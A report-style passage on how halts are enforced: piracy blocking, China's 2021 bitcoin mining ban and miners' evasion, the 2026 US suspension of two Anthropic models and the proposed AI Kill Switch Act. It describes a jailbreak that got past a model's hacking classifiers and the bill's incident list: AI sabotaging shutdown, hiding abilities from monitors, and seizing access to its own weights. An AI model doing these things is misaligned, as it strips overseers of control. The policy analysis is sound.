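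The increase in legal viewing was statistically clear but small, at 0.16 to 0.25 extra visits per affected person per month, or about one every four to six months. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the 2014 blocks brought paid services 44,000 to 60,000 additional subscribers in Great Britain, equal to 2.3 to 3.1 per cent of Netflix's growth there over a year.

A weakness of the method is that people classified as heavy users may just have been unusually active for a few months and would have cut back anyway. This cannot explain all the results, because after the 2012 block the heaviest users of The Pirate Bay increased their monthly visits to other torrent sites from 80 to 103. The fall in visits to unblocked sites in 2014 is less certain than the rise in legal viewing, since heavy users had begun to cut back before the block. The researchers' university centre also received gifts from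 the film industry, though they say the industry had no control over the work.

How long the effect lasted is unknown, because the data stop three months after each wave. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports that newer studies also found more legal viewing, but that the longer-term effect had not been studied.

Centralised storage gave the authorities a better target. Megaupload held more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material on its own servers, and when the authorities closed it, links to its files across the web stopped working. According to a study that Danaher and colleagues cite, digital revenue from Hollywood films then rose by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent. The closure of Kino.to, a German site that only linked to films stored elsewhere, led to new link sites but did not increase legal viewing.

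### The cost of the next copy

Even the Megaupload closure did not delete films that people had already saved at home. Deleting most copies of a popular file would not help for long either. Suppose a million people have a song and an order somehow deletes 99 per cent of the copies, leaving 10,000. If everyone who has the song gives it to one more person each week, the number of copies doubles weekly and passes a million again in seven weeks (10,000 × 2^7 = 1.28 million).

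An order can still make the next copy more expensive in time, trouble or risk. As a simple model, a person will pay for a song if

price < time and trouble of copying + expected penalty

Suppose a song costs 99 cents, and a listener values their time at $6 an hour and faces a negligible risk of a penalty. If a free copy takes two minutes to find, the search takes time worth 20 cents, and the listener will copy the song. If blocked sites and mislabelled files raise the search to ten minutes, that time is worth a dollar, and the listener will buy the song. The price matters as much as the enforcement, and without a legal service the listener can only search longer or go without.

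Legal services attracted many people. In November 2003, 3.2 million Americans visited Napster.com, newly reopened under new owners as a paid service. By 2008 Apple's iTunes store had sold 5 billion songs and was the largest music retailer in the United States. Yet the record industry's international body estimated that year that people downloaded 20 songs illegally for every one they bought. Pew's surveys are the only evidence here that about half of downloaders stopped, and they are also the easiest evidence to doubt. Partial measures and legal services clearly changed many users' behaviour in the 2000s, but the claim that they changed most users' behaviour is therefore too strong.

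Netflix's growth in Britain suggests that a convenient service can do more than blocking does. Netflix gained 1.9 million subscribers there between 2014 and 2015, more than thirty times the number that Danaher and colleagues attribute to the blocks, though many of the new subscribers had probably never pirated a film.

The record companies could benefit from such partial changes because every extra sale brought in money, even while free copies still circulated. The same result would be much less reassuring for a leaked AI model that a single holder could use to do serious harm. Some copying also needed no network. In a May 2007 survey that EFF cites, CDs copied between friends accounted for 37 per cent of all music consumption, more than file sharing.

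## China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining

When the Chinese government banned bitcoin mining in 2021, officials could look for heavy electricity use, because a large mine can use as much as a factory. Most of the visible industry shut down within about five weeks. Worldwide, mining returned to nearly its old level in another six months, as owners moved their machines abroad or kept running them in secret.

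### How mining works

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Computers around the world keep a shared record of payments, and about every ten minutes one of them wins the right to add a batch of payments and collect new coins. To win, a miner has to find a number that passes a mathematical test, and the only practical way is to guess. Miners use specialised machines that make trillions of guesses a second, so electricity is their main running cost. No guess depends on any other, so the machines can work anywhere with power and an internet connection. Most miners join a pool, a service that combines their guesses and shares out the winnings.

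The network's hashrate is the total number of guesses all the machines make per second. The usual unit is the exahash per second (EH/s), or a billion billion guesses a second. About every two weeks the software adjusts the difficulty of the test, so the network issues coins at much the same rate however many machines are running. This adjustment weakens any national ban, because if half the world's machines stop, each of the others soon earns about twice as many coins, which gives people elsewhere a reason to plug in more.

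### From a statement in May to a notice in September

On 21 May 2021 a financial stability committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading. The government had banned trading in 2017, but according to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*, the State Council had never targeted mining companies before. Lau's *Crypto miners pull out of China as Beijing intensifies its crypto crackdown* (2021) reported that operators were already leaving by the following Monday.

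Provincial governments then closed the mines. In mid-June, after several other provinces had acted, Sichuan ordered 26 mines to shut, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2021). The timing was bad for miners, many of whom moved their machines to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower was cheap. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) found that the province's share of Chinese mining had risen from 14.9 to 61.1 per cent during the 2020 season.

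The worldwide hashrate reached its lowest point on 27 June. Almost three months later, on 24 September, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and ten other authorities published the national notice. It prohibited new mining projects, and Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) explains that preventing them would count when governments were assessed on saving energy. Most of the mines that officials could easily find had closed by then, so the notice served mainly to keep them closed.

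### Where officials applied pressure

Electricity was the most direct control point. A large mine is hard to hide from its power company, and officials in Sichuan gave power companies a list of mines to cut off. Small miners were harder to spot. In November 2021 a spokeswoman for the planning agency said it would focus on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned bodies that mined. According to China Daily's *China to tighten virtual currency mining regulation*, the agency was also considering punitive electricity prices for people who mined on household rates.

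Data centres were another place where mining machines could run unnoticed. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022) gave the city's data-centre operators until 25 June 2022 to return a signed pledge not to take part in mining. It also ordered them to check their buildings at once and stop any customers who were mining. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher power prices and a mark against their official credit record. This is close to Kraakman's gatekeeper liability, since an operator could be penalised for what a tenant did.

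Pressure on payment companies probably did less to stop mining. Industry associations had told financial firms not to price goods in virtual currency or insure virtual-currency businesses, and had told internet platforms not to serve them, according to China's State Council website. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, also summoned several of the largest banks and the payment company Alipay, as it describes in *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions*. These measures made it harder to buy and sell bitcoin for yuan. But the bitcoin network pays miners in coins without using a bank, and a miner with an account abroad could sell the coins there.

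### Estimates of mining in China

The best-known estimates of where miners work come from the University of Cambridge. The April 2021 column below is from Rauchs, and the other two are from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

| Share of worldwide hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46.0% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
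| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Iran | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

News reports during the crackdown often gave China a much larger share. Hong Kong Free Press put it at nearly 80 per cent, close to Rauchs's figure of 75.5 per cent for September 2019. The share had fallen a long way since then, so miners forced to leave in 2021 were joining an industry that was already growing abroad.

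Researchers infer a miner's location from the IP address that a mining pool sees when the miner's machine connects to its server. The address usually indicates a country. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance received totals by country from three or four pools, which together had about a third of the world's hashrate, and assumed that the rest was distributed in the same way. Several of these pools had been based in China, so the sample could have exaggerated China's share.

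A miner can disguise its location with a VPN or a similar relay called a proxy. The Cambridge map showed about 3 per cent of the world's mining in Germany and 2 per cent in Ireland, although the researchers knew of no significant mines in either country. A distant proxy slows the connection, and a miner whose winning number arrives late may lose the reward, so miners prefer a nearby proxy if they think it is safe.

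China's reported share was zero in July and August 2021 and jumped to 22.3 per cent in September. Nobody could have built enough hidden mines in a month to explain that rise. The Cambridge researchers think many Chinese miners never stopped, but hid behind foreign proxies at first and switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident.

A rough check on the Cambridge figures supports this. They imply that the worldwide total rose by 16 EH/s, from about 121 EH/s in August to 137 EH/s in September. China's reported total rose by 30 EH/s, so the reported total for all other countries must have fallen by about 14 EH/s, even though miners were switching machines back on abroad. Most of that 14 EH/s had probably been in China all along. If so, China still had at least a tenth of the world's mining when its reported share was zero.

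China's 46 per cent share of bitcoin mining in April 2021 would have been between 70 and 90 EH/s, depending on the size of the network that month. By January 2022 its reported total was about 40 EH/s, so roughly half of the country's mining had survived the ban or come back within eight months of the first announcement.

### The worldwide fall and recovery

Miners cannot disguise the worldwide hash rate with a VPN, because researchers estimate it from how often anyone finds a winning number. According to the Cambridge figures, it had fallen by about 70 per cent, to 57.47 EH/s, by 27 June 2021. By 21 December it had almost returned to its level before the ban, reaching 193.64 EH/s.

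The low point probably exaggerates the fall. Miners find winning numbers at random, so an estimate for a single day can be well off. If China's 46 per cent had disappeared and nothing else had changed, more than 100 EH/s would have remained. China's true share may also have been above 46 per cent by June, when Sichuan's rainy season was under way. Fortune (2021) dated the low to early July and reported about two months later that the hashrate had since risen by as much as 55 per cent.

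In February 2022 the hashrate reached a record 248 EH/s. It might have reached that level sooner without the ban, so its recovery does not prove that the ban had no lasting effect on mining worldwide.

### Where the machines went

Some Chinese owners sold their machines second-hand, and others sent them to countries such as Kazakhstan, according to an interview in The Information during the closures. *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026) lists North America, Latin America, Central Asia and Africa as the main destinations. No source tracked individual machines, so the destinations can only be inferred from changes in each country's hashrate.

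The United States gained the most hashrate, rising from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s the following January. Not all of the increase came from China. The operator interviewed in The Information was already planning to add 100,000 machines, or about 10 EH/s, in North America within a year, and other American miners were also buying new machines.

Kazakhstan was nearer to China but soon ran short of electricity. Its hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. Power cuts towards the end of the year and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 forced miners to suspend work, and the government raised their taxes and pursued unregistered miners. Russia's reported hashrate fell by more than a third between August and January. The Cambridge researchers suggest that the Russian central bank's hostility to mining discouraged miners, though some of the August total could also have come from Chinese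 miners using Russian proxies.

Many Chinese miners were used to moving their machines between Xinjiang and Sichuan every year. Shipping them overseas took longer and cost more, but finding somewhere to plug them in was probably harder. Producing 70 EH/s would take 700,000 machines making 100 trillion guesses a second each, the speed of the new machines in The Information's interview. If each used 3.25 kilowatts, they would need about 2.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Older machines would need more power for the same hash rate. Owners had to find a host with spare space and a suitable power contract, or wait for someone to build a site. American mining was concentrated in a few states, with 31 per cent of it in Georgia at the end of 2021. The Cambridge researchers think cheap power, available hosting space and friendly laws drew miners to these states.

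The move abroad partly suited the Chinese government, which wanted to save energy at home and reduce financial risk. It was less helpful for carbon emissions, which officials had also given as a reason for the ban. The Cambridge researchers cite work suggesting that the ban made bitcoin's environmental footprint worse. Miners who left Sichuan gave up its hydropower, and some ended up on grids that burned more coal and gas.

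### Mining in China in 2025 and 2026

Mining inside China later grew again. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) ranked China third at the end of 2025, with 14.1 per cent of global hashrate, or about 145 EH/s. The data firm CryptoQuant estimated 15 to 20 per cent. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes a method that combines pool data with information on machine sales and the software that machines run. Its figures are therefore not a direct continuation of the Cambridge series.

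At 145 EH/s, China was mining more than before the ban, but not necessarily with more machines. A report from Xinjiang that December implied that each machine made about 250 trillion guesses a second, two and a half times the speed of new American machines in 2021.

Sales figures also point to a revival. Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025), citing a Reuters investigation, reports that the mining-machine maker Canaan earned 30.3 per cent of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8 per cent in 2022. Canaan pointed out that making and selling the machines was still legal there, and officials had left suppliers in business during four years of closing mines.

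Neither the planning agency nor the Xinjiang government answered Reuters' questions, so the explanations for the lax enforcement come from miners and industry analysts. The price of bitcoin had risen to a record in October 2025. Some local governments short of money had built too many data centres, and remote regions had more electricity than they could use. Mines were customers for both the spare data-centre capacity and the spare electricity, so local governments stood to lose income if they enforced the ban strictly. A former miner in Sichuan, who had quit because of the ban but whose friends had recently resumed mining, told Reuters that "people who get cheap electricity are still mining". Beijing also seemed to be softening its attitude to digital currencies. According to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025), officials tolerated mines in remote parts of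 Xinjiang as long as the operators kept quiet about them.

Some operators boasted about their mines on social media, which may have led to the inspections in Xinjiang that December. An industry figure claimed that at least 400,000 machines had shut down and that the hashrate had dropped by 100 EH/s in a day. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) cites several industry sources who supported an estimate of that size. Such a drop would have been more than two-thirds of all the mining Hashrate Index attributed to China. TheEnergyMag compared individual pools' reports and found the steepest falls at two pools serving mainly North America, where mines were cutting their power use during a cold spell. Most pools recovered within days. Only SpiderPool stayed down, by about 20 EH/s, which is a more credible estimate of the lasting shutdown. Other Xinjiang miners may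 have switched off for a weekend and returned once the inspectors had left.

In February 2026, eight government authorities issued a notice tightening the rules. According to Liao, Xia and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, it kept the ban on new mines and the policy of inspecting and closing existing ones. Tiger Brokers' *Eight Chinese Authorities Issue Enhanced Virtual Currency Regulations* adds that it made provincial governments responsible for overseeing the closures and barred manufacturers from selling mining machines within China. The sales ban finally put pressure on a small number of suppliers, but it could not remove the machines miners already had.

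By the third quarter of 2026, China's hashrate was down to about 115 EH/s, or 12.2 per cent of the world total. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) attributes the decline over the year to enforcement in Xinjiang. But bitcoin had also lost half its value since October 2025, and unprofitable mines were closing everywhere. According to Hashrate Index, China's hashrate fell by 17 per cent between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while the world total fell by only about 3 per cent, so enforcement was probably the main cause of China's decline in those months. In the following quarter, China's hashrate fell by less than the world's.

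### How far mining resembles AI

Like bitcoin miners, AI developers need specialised chips and a lot of power, and both can move their hardware out of a country that orders a halt, or smuggle it into one. But a large training run is harder to break up and hide than a mine of the same size, because it joins thousands of accelerators in a single calculation and they have to keep exchanging results over very fast links. Spreading the work over many distant sites is possible but makes those exchanges much slower. Mining machines each work alone, so a miner can divide ten thousand of them among a hundred sheds and lose very little. Inference is more like mining, because separate groups of chips can each run a copy of the model and answer different users. But data centres that serve AI customers have to run almost without interruption, while miners can switch off during an inspection and lose only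 the coins they would have earned.

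## The 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models and the shutdown bill that followed

On 12 June 2026 the American government forced a frontier AI model out of use for the first time. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within hours the company switched both off for everyone. Unlike Bitcoin miners, who could ship their machines abroad, users of these hosted models had nothing to move.

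The order is good evidence of how fast a control point in AI can act. It is weaker evidence about stopping AI as a whole, because it covered only two products from one company.

### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

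The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was obeying the order and explained why it disagreed.

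Two weeks later, on 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners of Anthropic, along with the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, which came back first because it had a short list of known users. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

News reports differ on how long the suspension lasted. The headline of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives two weeks, while Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, gives about three. The controls lasted 18 days, and most Fable 5 users regained access the day after they ended. S&P Global (2026) calls the reversal partial, possibly because Anthropic was still negotiating on 30 June over which other partners could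 use Mythos 5.

Napster kept operating for many months while it fought the record companies in court, whereas Anthropic complied first and argued afterwards. Its managers had a strong reason to comply, because wilful violations of the Export Control Reform Act can bring up to twenty years in prison.

### Why a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a computer is, but a Canadian engineer in Seattle may share one with an American in the next office. The order applied to the Canadian, unless he or she was a permanent resident of the United States, but not to the American.

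Business customers made the sorting even harder because many of them reach a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic might see thousands of requests from one company's software without knowing which employee had made each one. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that foreign employees and contractors could be using the models through sales platforms or coding tools that called them in the background.

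In Kraakman's terms, the government had asked Anthropic to act as a bouncer applying a simple test, but Anthropic had no such test. Checking documents for hundreds of millions of people would have taken far longer than 90 minutes, so the only quick way to exclude every foreigner was to cut off all users.

Customers could also use Fable 5 through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. After Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the company withdrew the model from these platforms too. One letter was enough because a developer that keeps control of the weights can choose which firms serve the model. Greenberg Traurig still advised companies to check whether any managed service or secondary platform was routing requests to the suspended models. This advice was a precaution, not evidence that any provider had ignored the suspension. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored its own services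 first and promised to re-enable the three cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

### What people could use instead

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online, as did its rivals' models. A programmer who lost Fable 5 on Friday evening could switch to Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within minutes. Switching took more work for companies that had built a suspended model into their products. Greenberg Traurig told them to look for old model names and automatic fallbacks in their systems, and to check that contracts and internal rules allowed the replacement.

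How well the halt worked therefore depends on which activity one measures. It stopped close to 100 per cent of the use of Fable 5, because nearly all of that use passed through Anthropic, which complied, and nobody outside the company had a copy to run. It probably stopped almost none of the wider use of capable AI models to write or inspect software, because users could easily switch to other models.

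The think tank CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt cybersecurity defenders and angered Europeans, while Chinese competitors gained ground. Defenders certainly lost their best tool for two weeks or more. The commercial effect is less clear, because 18 days is a short time for customers to switch suppliers permanently.

The government also narrowed the alternatives without issuing another order. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

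### The disputed jailbreak

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon was an unlikely source, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of the company's computing power.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak worked, that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety, and the government reluctantly issued the order as a last resort. He hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return as soon as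 possible (InfoQ, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and by that evening the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Testers inside and outside the government had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.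 No developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so Anthropic thought that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic did not object to the power itself, and said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a similar power in an essay days earlier.

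Anthropic later acknowledged one point in the government's favor, that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had not mentioned. But when Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them produced the same demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not take this ability away from anyone. Anthropic has the most to gain from these results, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check.

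The government had a better argument than the flaws in the Amazon report. Anthropic itself considered the model the best in the industry at hacking. Only the safeguards kept the public from using that ability, and somebody had just got past one of them. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, and that the jailbreak had not gone beyond this safety margin. The two sides disagreed about how serious a breach must be to justify a recall. They had no agreed scale for measuring severity, and Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

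Some of the suspicion about the government's motives came from a dispute earlier that year, when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also publicly celebrated the new controls. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. That is a fair reason for doubt, but Amazon's involvement makes it hard to explain the controls as only a political vendetta.

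The suspension ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Judge Patel had thought 99.4 per cent insufficient for Napster's filter, but the Commerce Department accepted that the classifier would miss a small share of cases. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them.

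### Whether export law covered the order

Export controls usually restrict what companies ship abroad. They also cover a "deemed export", which happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person. The Commerce Department can impose a new licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and without public consultation. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

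Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

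The second provision fits the order badly. It concerns particular users in particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person in the world.

A harder problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never obtains the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

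Two arguments might support the order. An essay on the blog of the Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, considers distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train another. If distillation can copy a model's abilities, giving someone access may amount to transferring the technology. The essay responds that a skilled person can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein suggests instead that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, such as instructions needed to build a cyber weapon. However, the letter named the models and not any kind of answer.

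Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal framework plausible on its face. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, found its legal basis novel and uncertain. The essay's judgement is more convincing, because the order had a firm legal basis only for foreign employees who handled the weights. Those employees were also among the people Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

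Four members of Congress, two from each party, raised similar doubts on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, and what would persuade it to lift the order. Kessler told Congress in July that other departments do not necessarily review "is informed" letters the way they review licence applications.

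Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably removed most of the need for a court ruling. The threat of such controls remains useful to the government. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how officials could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal".

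### California's forerunner

California's legislature had already passed a bill with a shutdown requirement, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of any model that cost more than $100 million to train. The requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who had rented enough computing power to train such a model.

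Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued in his veto message that a test based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident probably affected the bill's timing and publicity more than its contents, since the text on Lieu's website (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a drafting date of 13 July. News reports nonetheless treated the incident as the trigger.

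The bill applies to "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At $2 per accelerator-hour, for example, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 104 days on 20,000 accelerators. If the hourly price halved, a developer could use twice as much computation before reaching the threshold.

A company is a "covered entity" only if it meets all three of these conditions:

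1. It operates a covered technology, or a system that includes one.
2. It makes the technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Companies are exempt if they operate or offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

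The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to issue rules. Covered companies would then have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The list does not mention training, so a company could apparently comply while training a successor. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

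### Which companies the bill would reach

| Case | Operates a covered model | Offers it to others as a service | Earned $500 million from it last year | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hosted model | Yes | Yes | Usually, once established | Yes |
| Model used only inside its developer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firm that only publishes weights | Possibly, for its own use | Doubtful | Unlikely | Probably not |
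| Small company running a downloaded model | Yes | Yes, if it sells a service | No | No |

The drafters evidently had large hosted models in mind, but the bill's revenue condition may exclude new ones. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. Read literally, the bill would not have covered Anthropic for Fable 5 until January 2027 at the earliest, and then only if the model had earned $500 million by the end of 2026. Officials might avoid this delay by counting a company's successive models as one technology. They would also have to update the definition of a covered entity every year.

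A model that its developer keeps for internal use fails the second condition, however capable it is. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July incident involved a model OpenAI had not released. The incident also began during a test, and the bill excludes incidents in "structured testing". Because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, lawyers could argue that the exclusion no longer applies once a test affects another company's systems. Even then, the bill probably would not cover the model, because it was unreleased.

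A firm that publishes weights and sells no service is unlikely to earn $500 million from them, and a download may not count as a "similar mechanism". The department must consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions, so later rules could try to cover such firms. But these firms cannot stop inference on other people's computers, so holding them to the same shutdown duty would in practice forbid them to publish weights.

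The small company running a downloaded model meets the first two conditions if it sells a service, but not the third. If a thousand such companies each earned $1 million a year from the same model, the bill would cover none of them, even though together they took in $1 billion. A large cloud firm that served the model could be covered and ordered to stop, but its customers could then switch to one of the small companies.

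### Incidents, orders and appeals

The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Four kinds of event would qualify, provided they happened outside testing:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
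- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

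The June suspension would probably not have qualified under this list. Officials feared what people might do with Fable 5, the model the Amazon researchers were testing, whereas the bill mainly covers systems that act against their makers' intentions. An order would also require an incident that has already happened. Some qualifying events are early warnings, such as an attempt to evade monitoring, but a credible risk alone would not be enough. Companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so the department might hear about an emergency two weeks late.

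Each order would go to the company involved in the incident and would have to be proportionate to the incident. The bill therefore would not let the government halt the whole industry at once. The company would have to preserve the weights, warn its users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check its compliance.

The civil penalty for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company at the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from the model, so the higher penalty would be almost fifteen times that. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15 per cent of daily revenue. The department could also ask the attorney general to sue, which may matter more to the largest companies.

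A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary would have five days to answer. No reply would count as a refusal, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no limit on how long an order may last and no criteria for lifting one, although Lieu had signed the June letter asking the Commerce Department for such criteria.

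### The sponsors' case and the bill's progress

Lieu and Moran argue that the government needs clear authority before an emergency. Lieu describes the danger as an advanced model that has "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). Moran presented the bill as compatible with progress, saying AI would keep advancing "and it should" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* lists among the bill's supporters the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which both campaign on the risks of advanced AI.

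The sponsors also cited the June suspension. It supports their argument in one way, since the government had no better law to use and stretched an export law instead. A statute with stated grounds, a report to Congress and a route to court would improve on a private letter. But the suspension also makes the technical part of the bill look less urgent, because Anthropic could already switch off its hosted models within hours without a law requiring that ability.

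By 5 October the bill had at least eleven cosponsors, according to PolicyRisk, including the Republicans Moran and Anna Paulina Luna. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If Congress does not, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but Lieu will then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and will control the chamber from January.

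The bill competes with the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which concerns risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties in these areas. Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and Trahan proposed a change in that direction in November.

### The proposed British shutdown power

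The British Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power before the Anthropic suspension. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would have given ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. Eleven other MPs signed it, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, along with an independent.

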